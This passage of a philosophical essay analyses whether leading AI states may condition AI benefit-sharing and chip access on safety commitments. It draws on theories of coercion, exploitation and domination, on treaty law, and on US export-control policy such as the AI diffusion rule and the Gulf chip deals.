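L can also argue that requiring R not to endanger the world adds nothing to R's existing duties. Everyone has a duty not to endanger others, whether or not anyone offers them a benefit. *Share Benefits and Burdens Equitably* (Shue, 2015) rejects as archaic the idea that sovereignty lets a nation ignore the vital interests of people far away. If that idea is no defence for rich emitters, R can't use it to defend a dangerous training run. The condition then takes nothing from R that it had a right to keep.

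This reply justifies L in withholding some things. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates says that nobody should return a borrowed weapon to a friend who has since gone mad, although the friend owns it. L may likewise refuse to send chips to a government that would use them to develop a biological weapon. The danger of the chips in that government's hands justifies this refusal, but it does not justify withholding harmless benefits. L could send cash or monitored services of equal value, and if it withheld those too, it would be using the debt as leverage.

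Setting terms on harmless benefits needs a different justification. An employer may not withhold a worker's wages because the worker drives dangerously, even though the worker has a duty to drive safely. The two duties are separate, and the police can enforce the second. The comparison is weaker between countries because there is no world police force. If R were building something that could kill millions of people, and stopping a payment were the mildest way to halt it, L could justify stopping the payment as defence. But that justification requires a serious danger from R in particular, so it would not support a standing rule that countries with no dangerous project must sign up before they receive anything.

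Many safety conditions also go beyond what the duty requires. A compute limit forbids even careful projects, and proposals for where regulation should begin differ ten-thousandfold, so they can hardly all describe one obvious duty. Who decides what counts as dangerous also matters. LaForge (2024), in *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance*, cites a review of nearly 500 AI policies, standards and guidelines from 2011 to 2023. Two-thirds came from the United States, Europe or China, and 7% from Latin America and Africa. LaForge argues that reporting rules that suit Brussels could stifle start-ups in Nairobi, and that developing countries worry less about misuse than about "missed use", the loss of what AI could do for farming, health and schools. R can therefore accept a duty not to endanger others and still deny that L's rules describe that duty.

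A leading state that appeals to the duty not to endanger others shows good faith only if it also applies that duty at home, where the most powerful models are.

### Linking benefits to standards for the sake of justice

The replies so far are meant to show that a condition takes nothing unfairly from the recipient. A bolder reply is that conditions can make the world more just. Barry and Reddy (2006), in *International Trade and Labor Standards*, defend what they call linkage, which makes countries' rights to trade depend on whether they promote basic standards for wages and working conditions. They start from an aim they think their opponents share, to improve the lives of the world's less advantaged people.

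One argument for linking market access to labour standards starts from conditions that almost everyone accepts at home. A factory owner may not make and sell goods inside a country while ignoring its labour laws. Critics of linkage therefore have to explain why the same kind of condition is unacceptable in international trade. Linkage also doesn't have to punish anyone, because a scheme can give extra market access to countries that improve their standards and take nothing from the others.

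Barry and Reddy take seriously the objections that rich countries might use labour standards as an excuse to keep out cheap imports, and that poor workers might lose their jobs. They also discuss the economist Jagdish Bhagwati's argument that a single institution given two aims will achieve neither. That objection would count against most of the AI proposals and support sharing benefits for development while negotiating safety elsewhere. Critics also say that developing countries will never agree to linkage. Barry and Reddy respond by citing a survey in which 95% of trade union members in the global South favoured trade agreements that protect core labour standards, which suggests that workers may welcome conditions that their governments resist.

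They conclude that linkage is defensible only if it passes three tests:

- Nobody imposes the scheme. It comes, ideally, from negotiations that are fair and free of coercion.
- It follows transparent rules, so that no country can decide alone whether another has complied.
- Rich countries carry an adequate part of the costs.

*Chips for Peace* comes closest to passing. O'Keefe wants likely recipients to help shape the commitments and regards the benefits as compensation for the cost of regulation, but the possible limits on non-members' chips are hard to reconcile with the ban on imposing a scheme. MIRI's draft does worse because its executive council would initially consist of the United States and China and because non-members could face sanctions or even military action.

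The case for linkage only partly carries over to AI. Labour standards are meant to help workers in the countries that must meet them, whereas a safety condition protects people everywhere, so R would bear a cost largely for the sake of others. Cost sharing can correct this, but L would have to pay 6 to cover R's compliance cost, and if it also owed R 4, the package would have to be worth 10 instead of 9.

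A larger gap is that Barry and Reddy discuss rights to trade under a common set of rules. The members of a trading system create many of those rights together and can decide together what conditions to attach. But people have a claim to unpaid wages and compensation for risk before any treaty exists, so Shue's point about standards that precede agreements applies in full. Even though linkage can be a just way to distribute new advantages, it may not be a just way to pay people what they are already owed.

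### Which conditions survive

Whatever the ground of the claim, L may withhold a dangerous form of what it owes if it provides a safer one. It may never use the owed share to win an exclusive contract or a vote at the United Nations, which have nothing to do with the claim or with anyone's safety. Whether L may set terms between these extremes depends on the ground.

| Ground of the claim | Conditions that can attach to the owed share | Conditions that cannot |
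|---|---|---|
| Contribution of data and labour | Proof that the money reaches the contributors | Any safety condition on their government |
| Risk imposed without consent | None, though any risk that R imposes on L can reduce the sum | Regulation, compute limits or treaty membership as the price of compensation |
| Right to share in scientific progress | Safeguards on how people use the application | Limits on unrelated AI projects; treaty membership |
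| Relief of poverty | Proof that the aid reaches the poor | Any safety condition unrelated to the aid |
| Equality | Regulation, inspections and compute limits that L accepts too, with the costs shared | Limits that bind only the recipient |

Treaty membership is hard to justify as a condition because it depends on a government's signature, while most of these claims belong to individuals. If R's parliament votes against a treaty, a sick child in R has done nothing to forfeit the benefits of medical research. Membership is easier to defend when the claim is based on equality, because the treaty may be the common project whose gains and burdens the members are dividing. Even then, a state that follows every rule but cannot join, as might happen to Taiwan, should not lose its share.

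The argument from entitlement therefore rules out many conditions, but mostly on benefits that leading states have little safety reason to control. Claims based on contribution, compensation and poverty relief are claims to money, and the right to share in scientific progress is a right to useful applications. Only equality might give R a claim to frontier chips or model weights, and Nagel rejects that ground. Under the other four, L can meet its obligations with money and services and still decide on what terms, if any, to supply advanced compute. But if R already buys chips through ordinary trade, a threat to stop those sales may be coercive even if L never owed R any chips.

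## The coercion objection: when an offer is really a threat

Suppose a longtime donor to a college says she will stop giving unless it admits more women. She does not owe the college more money and her demand is just, yet she is using its need for her money to change its policy. In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman (1981) takes this example from the philosopher Daniel Lyons and calls it a coercive threat. A leading state that threatens to stop selling chips is in a similar position. It may have no duty to sell them, and it may want something reasonable in return, but the buyer can still complain that it had no real choice. Judging that complaint requires a way to tell a threat from an offer.

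### Threats, offers and baselines

Most modern discussions start from "Coercion" (1969), an essay by the American philosopher Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* entry gives a simplified version of his definition. One person coerces another out of doing something when the first credibly announces a consequence that would make it less attractive, and the second holds back partly to avoid that consequence. Coercion has to succeed under this definition, so a robber whose victim laughs and walks away has only tried to coerce her. The definition also leaves out direct force, such as dragging someone into a cell, which many older writers treated as a central case of coercion.

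An ordinary offer has the same structure as a threat. A robber or a company that sells a life-saving drug could say "Your money or your life", and either way the listener pays or dies. The difference is in the baseline, which here is what would have happened to her without the robber or the company. The robber is threatening her because she would have been safe without him. The company is making an offer because, if she refuses, she dies of a disease she already had. In general, a proposal is a threat if refusing it leaves the person worse off than the baseline.

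Nozick described the baseline as the "normal or natural or expected course of events", but "normal" can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his slave case, an owner beats his slave every morning for no reason, then one day promises to skip the next beating if the slave performs some task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, because a slave who refuses is no worse off than on any other day. But it is a threat compared with what ought to happen, because nobody should beat or own him.

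Nozick thought the slave owner was making a threat, and suggested using whichever baseline the recipient prefers. This is not always the moral baseline. In another of Nozick's cases, a dealer who normally sells an addict a dose for $20 will now supply it only if the addict beats somebody up. Morally, the dealer should not be selling drugs at all, but the addict prefers the usual sale, so Nozick counts the new terms as a threat.

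Alan Wertheimer's book *Coercion* (1987) relies mainly on a moralized baseline, which is set by what the recipient ought to have. On this account, a proposal coerces someone if it passes two tests. The proposer must threaten to make the recipient worse off than she ought to be, usually by violating her rights, and the recipient must have no reasonable choice except to give in. A threat to trample someone's flowers passes the first test but would rarely pass the second. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, Wertheimer accepted that several baselines can be useful and that the choice among them depends on what is at issue.

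A moralized baseline explains some ordinary judgments well. Kiener's encyclopedia article *Coercion* compares an employer who says "sleep with me or I will fire you" with one who says "do your job properly or I will fire you". Both threaten dismissal, but only the demand for sex seems coercive. But a police officer who shouts "drop the gun or I will shoot" also seems to coerce, even though she acts rightly.

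Zimmerman's deeper objection is that, with a moralized baseline, people must settle who had a right to what before they can decide whether anything is coercive. People argue about coercion because they think it takes away freedom and is wrong for that reason, but on this baseline the important argument is over before they reach the question of coercion. This matters for AI because governments disagree about what they owe one another, and they could not agree on whether L was coercing R until they had settled that dispute.

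### The example run three ways

**Case A.** L proposes to give R its package of 9 if R meets the safety condition. Ordinary trade continues either way. If R complies, it ends at 10 + 9 − 6 = 13. If it refuses, it stays at 10. This is an offer because refusing leaves R with what it would have had without the proposal.

In **Case B**, L first imposes trade controls that cut R from 10 to 3. It then offers to restore the lost 7 if R meets the same condition. If R complies, it ends at 3 + 7 − 6 = 4. R accepts because 4 is better than 3, but it is far worse off than it was before the controls, at 10.

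**Case C.** L makes the same proposal as in case A, but it already owes R 5 unconditionally, on one of the grounds that might entitle a country to a share. R's moralized baseline is therefore 15. R gets 10 if it refuses and 13 if it complies, so either way it has less than it should.

A proposal can also combine a threat and an offer. Hillel Steiner, a political philosopher, coined the word "throffer" for this in his 1975 article "Individual Liberty". L would be making a throffer if it promised R the package of 9 for complying and threatened to cut its trade to 3 for refusing. *Coercive Offers* (Stevens 1988) explains that Steiner's test compares three outcomes: what the recipient gets by complying, by refusing, and if nobody had made the proposal. In an offer, refusing is as good as having no proposal, and complying is better. In a threat, both are worse than having no proposal, though complying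 is less bad. In a throffer, complying is better than having no proposal and refusing is worse.

| Case | R complies | R refuses | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 13 | 10 | 10 | Offer |
| B, compared with before the controls | 4 | 3 | 10 | Threat |
| B, compared with after the controls | 4 | 3 | 3 | Offer |
| C, compared with what R has | 13 | 10 | 10 | Offer |
| C, compared with what R should have | 13 | 10 | 15 | Threat |
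| A, plus a trade cut for refusing | 13 | 3 | 10 | Throffer |

R gains 3 by complying in case A and only 1 in case B, so it has a stronger reason to comply in case A. The size of the incentive therefore cannot explain why only case B seems coercive. The explanation has to be how L changed the outcome R gets if R refuses.

In case B, L also gets its safety condition met without compensating R, though L would probably announce the restored trade as a benefit worth 7. If R had adopted the safety measures on its own, before any controls, it would have ended at 10 − 6 = 4, which is what it gets by accepting L's terms.

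L cannot fix this by adding a small gift. Stevens criticises Steiner's test with the example of someone who says "take my handful of beans for your cow, or I will kill you". Under Steiner's test, this is a plain threat, because the victim would rather keep the cow and her life. Stevens calls it a throffer, because the beans make giving up the cow slightly more attractive. Likewise, if L added 1 to the 7 it restores, R would end at 5, and Steiner would call the proposal a threat while Stevens would call it a throffer. But refusing would still leave R with 3 instead of 10. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts throffers as threats for this reason.

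Case C is harder to classify because the answer depends on whether L owes a debt that it will probably deny. If the debt is real, L can turn case C into a genuine offer only by paying the 5 first and attaching its condition to something extra.

### Imposing a control and then selling relief from it

Case B is a simple version of a tactic that Dennis and colleagues warn about. They write that frontier AI states could put new controls on technology that would otherwise spread through the market. These states could then offer to ease the controls in return for agreements that include some benefit sharing but mainly protect their own technological lead.

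The tactic exploits the ambiguity in the baseline. If enough time passes between the controls and the offer, 3 begins to look like R's normal position, and L seems generous. Stevens uses an example to show why the delay should not matter. A highwayman points a gun at a traveller and says, "I am going to kill you." Some time later, with the gun still at her head, he says, "Your money or your life." By then she expects to die, so his proposal is an improvement, and any test based on her current expectations classifies it as an offer. But it would be absurd for him to plead in court that he had only widened her options. Stevens concludes that some offers are coercive.

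Zimmerman reaches the same conclusion and proposes that an offer is coercive if the person making it actively prevents the recipient from being in a feasible situation the recipient would strongly prefer. Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a man, leaves him on an island and then offers him a miserable job at the factory there. The man is glad to accept because he would otherwise starve. A rival owner, who had nothing to do with the kidnapping, offers him an equally bad job. Zimmerman thinks both owners exploit the man but only the kidnapper coerces him. Zimmerman also applies the rule to a dictator who takes away all civil rights and then gives them back one at a time in return for unpleasant tasks.

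By this rule, L coerces R in case B, since R would be at 10 without L's controls. L does not coerce R in case A because, even if R is poor, L is not what keeps it from having more than 10. The rule also has the advantage that it can be applied without first working out what L owes R. Wertheimer's test, by contrast, makes case B depend on whether R had a claim to keep trading. If L may sell to whomever it likes, R's moralized baseline falls to 3 and L has made an ordinary offer.

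Zimmerman is less sure about a pair of cases that an editor suggested. In one, a thief takes a man's car and offers to return it if he does a job. In the other, the man had stolen the car, and its rightful owner takes it back and makes the same offer. Zimmerman has no clear intuition about the owner's offer. A leading state that thinks it is entitled to withhold its exports will see itself as the owner taking back the car. But the comparison is imperfect, because R bought its chips rather than stealing them, and may have built hospitals and companies on the assumption that it could buy more.

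L's reasons for the controls may matter too. Zimmerman describes two prosecutors who each charge a suspect with trafficking in heroin and later offer a lesser charge. The first has a strong case and thinks of the bargain only afterwards. The second has a weak case and brings the heavier charge to frighten the suspect into a deal. Zimmerman thinks only the second makes a coercive offer. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since 2022, citing national security. If it would have kept a restriction anyway, but eases it for a country that accepts inspections, it resembles the first prosecutor. If it adds a restriction in order to have something to trade, it resembles the second. Outsiders will often find it hard to tell which is happening, though a restriction that appears shortly before negotiations and covers harmless products suggests that it was added as a bargaining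 chip.

The Stanford Encyclopedia suggests that the dispute over whether offers can coerce may be partly verbal. In Zimmerman's cases, the kidnapping or the seizure of rights is the coercive act, and the later offer merely takes advantage of it. On this account, R's complaint is about the controls, and the remedy is to lift them. Banning L's offer would leave R at 3, which is worse than the 4 it gets by accepting.

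### Offers to desperate recipients

Some philosophers think an offer can be coercive even if the person making it did nothing to cause the recipient's plight. In *Harm to Self* (1986), Joel Feinberg imagines a woman who cannot pay for the treatment that would save her child's life. A lecherous millionaire offers to pay for it if she sleeps with him. He did not make the child ill, and his offer gives her an option she did not have before. Feinberg still calls the offer coercive, because the millionaire has arranged her options so that she must comply or suffer something unacceptable.

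If Feinberg is right, even case A could be coercive. The figure of 10 doesn't measure how people in R live. Suppose that at 10, R cannot diagnose a disease that kills thousands of children, and L's package includes the diagnostic system. R's health minister would have about as much choice about accepting the package as the mother has about accepting her offer.

Feinberg's account measures coercion by the pressure the recipient feels, which leads to odd results. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that it makes an extremely tempting offer coercive, and that it counts someone terrified of being patted on the back as coerced by the threat of a pat. Feinberg's account would also mean that L coerces R more as L's package gets better. If L doubled the package to 18, R would find it much harder to refuse but would hardly have a stronger complaint.

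It seems better to keep "coercion" for cases in which L makes refusing worse for R, and to object to the millionaire because he takes unfair advantage of a desperate woman. If L can supply the diagnostic system at little cost, it may have a duty to do so without conditions. The choice of word matters less than what L should do in each case. In case B, L should remove the obstacle it put in R's way, whereas in the diagnostic case it should help R more or ask for less.

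### Join, or go without chips

The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would let members buy AI chips from one another and would deny them to everyone else. Most countries can already buy these chips, although the agreement's supporters can describe it as an offer of chips to anyone who joins. If 7 of R's 10 depends on imported chips, R drops to 3 by staying out and gets 10 − 6 = 4 by joining, as in case B.

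In an essay on countries that stay out, MIRI writes, "Remaining outside the agreement should be economically costly." The essay lists restrictions on raw materials for the AI supply chain, bans on importing AI services from non-members, and the disruption or sabotage of prohibited research. It also lists rewards for joining. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for socially beneficial work, and richer members would give poorer ones technical assistance and share their costs. The package combines threats with offers, so it is closest to a throffer, though whether a particular country would end up better or worse off than before depends on the size of the rewards.

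It also depends on whether non-members may rent monitored chips in member states, which the draft leaves open. Suppose renting would replace 4 of the 7 that R loses. R would then have 7 outside the agreement and 4 inside, so it would stay out. A country with no plans for a frontier industry might lose only 1 by complying. It would join, since it would have 9 inside and 7 outside, but it would still have less than 10. If the coalition's clusters and assistance were worth another 3 to it, it would end up with 12 and have some reason to be pleased with the agreement despite the threat.

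MIRI's supporters could object that 10 is the wrong baseline. They expect that without an agreement, somebody will build a superintelligence that nobody can control. If there were an even chance of a catastrophe that left R with nothing, R would get only 5 on average, not 10, and would be better off with 7 in a safe world, even as a non-member.

This is a good argument for an agreement, but it does not turn the denial of chips into an offer. R gets the added safety whether or not it joins, as long as enough other countries do, so L is making only the chips conditional on R's signature. A shopkeeper benefits from her city's police force, but an officer who says he will close her shop is still threatening her.

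Zimmerman's feasibility condition gives the supporters a better reply. An offer is coercive only if the situation the recipient would prefer is possible. If selling chips freely to non-members would make the agreement collapse, nobody can have both a safe world and an open chip market. Selling freely to a country with thousands of engineers and the money for large clusters may well have that effect. Selling to Malawi would make no difference to the agreement, yet a blanket rule treats the two countries alike.

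Zimmerman also considers a man who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then charges sick people an outrageous price. Zimmerman is inclined to say that this man coerces his customers, because he has prevented them from buying elsewhere, but that a man who owns the only penicillin left after an accident does not. ASML's monopoly on the most advanced chipmaking machines is more like the accident, since ASML has it because no other firm can make them. A coalition that required every important supplier to refuse the same customers would be cornering the market. MIRI expects that if China, the United States and their close allies joined, no outsider could make state-of-the-art chips.

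### Replies on behalf of leading states

Defenders of conditional sharing can point out that R agrees to the terms and gains from them. In case A, this fully answers the charge of coercion. In case B, R also gains, but only as a traveller gains by handing over her wallet instead of being shot. R's consent shows that 4 is better than 3, not that L was entitled to take away the 7.

R's consent could still have some force in case B. Kiener notes that a threat can be serious enough to wrong someone without being serious enough to cancel her consent. For example, a person who signs a contract because someone threatened to break her windows might still be bound by it if she could have called the police instead. Similarly, R might have a legitimate grievance about the controls and still be bound by the treaty it signed. Breaking the treaty would be an overreaction if R was always going to admit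 inspectors eventually, and other members that imposed no controls may be relying on R's promise.

A second defence is that the threat is coercive but justified, because it would prevent a catastrophe. Hardly anyone thinks coercion is always wrong. John Stuart Mill allowed it to prevent harm to others, and Immanuel Kant defended it as a hindrance to a hindrance to freedom, as when the threat of prison stops a kidnapper. A country about to build an uncontrollable superintelligence would be a much greater danger to others than a kidnapper, and a trade embargo would be a mild response.

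As with withholding a debt, this defence does not cover threats against a country that is doing nothing dangerous, unless its refusal helps a dangerous project elsewhere. Malawi's refusal might help one, since MIRI worries that firms and researchers could move to countries outside the agreement. But L could then ask Malawi only to promise not to host them.

Coercion also has to be necessary, and L may have a gentler option. In case A, any package worth more than 6 would persuade R to comply, so if L can offer one, it does not need case B. L might answer that some governments would want more than it could offer, or that paying countries to be safe would encourage others to start dangerous projects so that they would be paid too. Even then, L could impose the condition and afterwards give R the 6 it loses by complying, which would bring R back to 10. Governments do something similar when they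 force people to sell their land for a dam but pay them for it.

It also matters who does the coercing. Aquinas reserved the power to punish for the whole people or a public authority, and Kant wanted public law to settle disputes, because otherwise each side judges its own case. A council of two governments is not a public authority over countries that have no seat on it. Kant thought that individuals living without a state may force one another to set one up, but in *Toward Perpetual Peace* (1795) he refused to extend this argument to states, because they already have laws of their own. His argument therefore doesn't support forcing countries into a treaty.

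A third defence is that L wrongs nobody by refusing to supply something dangerous. A gun shop that turns away a customer who has threatened his neighbour does not coerce him, even if it promises to serve him once he has made peace. On Wertheimer's baseline the customer should not have the gun, so the refusal does not make him worse off than he ought to be. Nozick's rule gives a different answer if the shop has always served him, because he, like the addict, prefers the usual course of events. Wertheimer's answer seems better here, because a government that has been buying the means to endanger everybody has little ground for complaint when the sales stop.

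However, this defence only justifies withholding what is dangerous. The MIRI agreement would let a member run up to 16 H100 chips unmonitored, but a hospital in a non-member state could not buy even one. The coalition has a reason to be stricter with outsiders, because without inspectors it could not tell whether a hundred small buyers had pooled their chips. But that reason no longer applies if a non-member state lets inspectors count its chips. If the coalition still refused to sell, it would be using the chips to get that state to sign the agreement.

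Kiener describes a related test, which some philosophers apply to blackmail, of whether a threat is connected to the demand. A person may be free to report a crime to the police, but he may not threaten to report it unless the criminal joins a medical trial, because the trial has nothing to do with the crime. A ban on selling large clusters to countries that refuse inspection is the easiest part of the agreement to defend by this test, because inspection removes the danger that justifies the ban. Restrictions on AI services from firms that skip safety rules are also connected to the demand, and MIRI adds that such firms could undercut those that follow the rules. A visa ban on a country's tourists has no such connection and works only by making refusal painful.

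### What the law counts as coercion

International law recognises a much narrower range of coercion than most of these philosophers do. The main source is the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969). The United States signed the convention but never ratified it, though it accepts many of its rules as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Article 51 covers threats against the person who signs. If L's agents threatened to harm R's negotiator or reveal a secret about her private life, her signature would have no legal effect. The standard example is from March 1939, when German leaders bullied Emil Hácha, the president of Czechoslovakia, through the night until he signed his country over as a protectorate.

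Under Article 52, a treaty is void if it was procured by threatening or using force against a state in violation of the principles of the UN Charter. At the conference that adopted the Convention, nineteen states, most of them developing countries, proposed that "force" should include economic and political pressure. Western governments objected that this would make many treaties uncertain, and the sponsors did not press the proposal to a vote. The conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic coercion in the making of treaties. The declaration does not make such treaties void, so R would most likely be bound by a treaty it signed in case B.

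L's controls might still be unlawful in themselves. The leading case is *Nicaragua v. United States*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1986. The United States had stopped economic aid to Nicaragua in 1981, cut its sugar quota by 90% in 1983 and imposed a trade embargo in 1985. Nicaragua argued that this amounted to unlawful intervention. The Court described coercion as the essence of unlawful intervention, and held that the United States had intervened by arming and training the Contra rebels. But it did not regard the economic measures as breaching the customary rule against intervention. A state does not have to keep trading with another unless it has promised to.

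The United States had made such a promise to Nicaragua in a friendship treaty of 1956, and the Court held that the embargo broke it. The legal baseline is therefore moralized in a limited sense, because it includes what a state has a legal right to but not what it merely expects or needs. If R has no trade agreement with L, the law will treat case B much like case A. If both belong to the World Trade Organization, its rules forbid most export restrictions, but L would surely invoke the exception for essential security interests to restrict advanced chips.

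The military provisions of the MIRI agreement raise a more serious legal problem. If members threatened to bomb R's data centres unless it signed, Article 52 would void its signature, unless the Charter permitted the threat, for instance because the UN Security Council had authorised it. The threat in the draft applies to superintelligence projects, so a government could avoid it by ending its project without joining. That might keep Article 52 from voiding the treaty, but it would not make a strike lawful. The Charter allows force only with the Council's authority or in self-defence against an armed attack, and a training run that might one day produce a superintelligence does not easily fit the usual definition of one.

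## Unfair bargains and dependence on the supplier

In case A, R can refuse L's package and keep the 10 it gets from trade, so L does not coerce it. R might still complain that L is exploiting it by offering too little for something very valuable. Or it might complain that L will dominate it, because R will have to do whatever L wants once its hospitals run on L's systems. R could make the complaint about domination even if L's terms were generous.

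### Bargains that benefit both sides

Suppose L values R's compliance at 40, because it makes a catastrophe less likely, and the package costs L 5 to provide. L gains 40 − 5 = 35 and R gains 9 − 6 = 3, so R gets about 8% of the total gain of 38.

In *Exploitation* (1996), Alan Wertheimer pays special attention to deals like this one. He argues that one party exploits another by taking unfair advantage of it, and that this can happen even when both gain and consent. In an English salvage case of 1903, for example, a tug master offered to help a ship in danger for "£1,000 or no rope", and the ship's master agreed. The owners were better off paying £1,000 than losing the ship, but the court refused to enforce the price and awarded £200.

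It is surprisingly hard to explain what is wrong with such a deal. Wertheimer called the underlying idea the nonworseness claim, and the argument from it goes like this:

1. If L owes R nothing, it may leave R alone and offer it nothing.
2. The cheap package helps R a little, R accepts it, and it harms nobody else.
3. If L may do nothing for R, it cannot be wrong for L to do something that helps R a little and harms nobody else.
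4. Therefore, L does nothing wrong by offering the cheap package.

An example from the philosopher Joe Horton (2017) casts doubt on the third step. A building is about to collapse on two children. A passer-by can save one child or both, and would lose both arms in either rescue. He is permitted to walk away because the sacrifice is so great. But if he attempts a rescue, it would be wrong to save only one child, even though this leaves that child better off than if he had walked away.

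The example works because saving the second child requires no extra sacrifice. So L's terms are hardest to defend when it could improve them at little cost. Once L has a model, letting R's clinics use it more takes only computing time, and if L could add 6 to the value of the package by spending 1, refusing would be rather like leaving the second child. A larger cash payment, however, costs L as much as R gains, so the case for it has to be that dealing with someone creates a duty to deal fairly. For example, anyone who hires a cleaner should pay a decent wage, even though nobody has to hire one. Defenders of the nonworseness claim find it puzzling that hiring someone on bad terms could be worse than ignoring her.

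Wertheimer also thought that a bargain could be wrong even though nobody should prohibit it, since a ban would deprive R of its gain of 3. Whether R would lose that gain depends on what L would do next. L would still profit from offering a package worth much more than 9, so if recipient states agreed to refuse anything worth less than 20, they might well get 20. If L made up the difference in cash, R would gain 14 and L would gain 24. Wiaterek and Snoeij raise the possibility of such a joint effort, and suggest that India could lead on fairer deals because it is OpenAI's second-largest market.

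### What a fair split would be

The table shows what happens if L adds cash to its package.

| Terms | R's gain | L's gain | R's share of the joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package of 9 | 3 | 35 | 8% |
| Package plus 6 in cash | 9 | 29 | 24% |
| Package plus 16 in cash | 19 | 19 | 50% |
| Package plus 35 in cash | 38 | 0 | 100% |

Wertheimer warned against judging fairness by comparing gains, which counts against the obvious standard, an equal split. A surgeon who saves a patient's life for the usual fee gains a little money while the patient gains decades of life, yet few people would say that the patient has exploited the surgeon. Like the patient, L gains so much only because it had so much to fear. A share of 8% therefore does not by itself show that the deal is unfair.

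Wertheimer's preferred test was the price in a competitive market, where neither side could take advantage of the other's special need. For the ship, that is roughly what tugs would charge if several were nearby. The test is harder to apply to AI safety. If L needed only a few countries to comply and dozens were willing, competition would push the value of the package down to about R's cost of 6, and 9 would look generous. If L needed every country with large data centres, R would have no competitors, and the package could be worth anything from 6 to 44.

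A more practical test is whether L would give a richer country more for the same promise. Suppose that Q has as many chips as R and would also lose 6 by complying, but can hold out for 25. If L gives Q 25 and R 9, R gets less because it badly needs the diagnostic software in the package, not because its promise does less for safety. That seems a good reason to call the deal exploitative.

L could answer that it is buying safety for everyone, not making a profit. R does benefit from that safety. If compliance makes R's own people safer by an amount worth 4, R gains 7 out of a joint gain of 42, or about 17%. But a good purpose does not settle who should pay. When a village gives up building on its flood plain to protect a city downstream, the city should normally compensate it, and the number of people saved is hardly a reason to offer less. If other countries also become safer, they should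 contribute, which would reduce what L pays but not what R receives.

Safety does differ from profit in that avoiding a catastrophe gives L no money to spend, so L may be unable to pay another 16. R also has a weaker claim to payment for giving up a reckless project than for giving up a safe and profitable one.

Some of L's 40 may not come from safety, though. If a training limit binds R but not L, L also gets rid of a future competitor. Suppose this accounts for 15 of the 40. Preventing a catastrophe gives L no reason to keep those 15 for itself, especially since R loses the industry. The package of 9 would be easier to defend if L also offered it to countries that needed it less and accepted the same limit at home.

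### Access that a supplier can revoke

The philosopher Philip Pettit gave the best-known modern account of domination in *Republicanism* (1997). On his account, one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices without having to consider the other's interests or opinions. His standard example is a slave with a kindly master. The master never interferes, but the slave still has to flatter him and avoid annoying him, in case his mood changes. For Pettit, the master's power makes the slave unfree, whether or not the master uses it. Pettit has since applied the idea to relations between states.

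Dependence of this kind can grow out of a deal that was fair at the start. Suppose R accepts the package and ends at 13. Over five years, its clinics buy software designed for L's model, its technicians learn to use it, and the local company that sold an older system closes. If L then withdrew the package, R would fall to 6, below the 10 it had before the deal, and stay there until it had rebuilt what it lost.

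L can now ask for much more. At the start, R would have refused any condition that made it lose more than 9, because it would have ended below 10. Now it would accept a loss of 12, because that leaves it with 10 + 9 − 12 = 7, which is better than the 6 it would get by refusing, though worse than the 10 it would have had if it had never signed. Economists call this a hold-up problem. Whether the new demand is coercive depends on the baseline, but L has power over R even before it demands anything. R's foreign minister, knowing what L could do, will hesitate to criticise it at the United Nations.

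Unconditional sharing does not prevent this, since L can switch off free API access as easily as paid access. If L gives R a model's weights in return for inspections, R has accepted a condition but is much less exposed to being cut off.

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two critics of Pettit's theory, argue that freedom depends on how likely interference is, so a power that nobody will use takes away very little freedom. Every country also depends on foreign suppliers for something, and a country has less to fear if it can switch suppliers easily or if the supplier needs its exports. A leading state must also be able to withdraw a benefit in order to enforce a safety condition. But Pettit objects only to unchecked power. If L had to state its grounds in advance, give notice and accept independent review, it could still enforce the condition without having unchecked power over R.

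### American terms

The Biden administration published the AI diffusion rule in its last days, in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy advanced chips almost freely, while countries under arms embargoes, including China and Russia, remained cut off. According to *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy, 2025), each country in the large group in between could import the equivalent of 50,000 Nvidia H100s between 2025 and 2027, or twice that if its government signed an agreement with the United States. Data-centre companies could exceed the cap if they met strict security standards and reporting rules. American companies had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States.

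The security standards are close to safety conditions because they make it harder to steal a model or smuggle chips to a hostile army. The requirement to keep most chips in the United States mainly protects the American lead, and a recipient could not get it lifted by behaving more safely. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy describe the rule as a compromise between keeping control of powerful systems, promoting American products and gaining leverage over undecided countries. The United Arab Emirates, India and Singapore objected to being kept at least a generation behind the frontier, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed*.

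The Trump administration abandoned the rule before companies had to comply with it. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) report *Global Compute and National Security* (2025) describes the rule as rescinded, while *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), from the law firm Mayer Brown, refers to a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, the administration dropped both the country caps and the published terms for exceeding them.

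Just before this, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote that if Washington bargained with each country separately, it could ask for lower tariffs, higher military spending, less investment in China or lighter regulation of American technology companies. They recommend some hard bargaining themselves. In return for chips, the Gulf states would stop investing in Chinese AI, and India might buy American oil instead of Russian and crack down on chip smuggling. Of these demands, only the one about smuggling is clearly about security. A recipient may find a published cap, even one it dislikes, easier to accept than a negotiation in which any demand can come up.

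The May 2025 deals with the Gulf states were of this separate kind. CNAS reports plans for an enormous data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi and for the Emirates to import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year. The diffusion rule's basic cap allowed a tenth of that number over three years. A parallel deal with Saudi Arabia included more than $80 billion in AI investment between the two countries. The commercial terms were clearer than the security measures, which negotiators were still working out that July. There may have been diplomatic terms later. A 2026 headline in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East said the United States had relaxed chip curbs for the Emirates "Following Support in Iran Conflict", though this may describe only the timing.

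The Emirates has money, energy and other possible partners, so it would be odd to call it exploited. Poor countries, by contrast, may not be offered a bargain at all. In *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, Mills (2026) cites a UN envoy's estimate that researchers and developers in all of Africa have access to fewer than 1,000 graphics processors.

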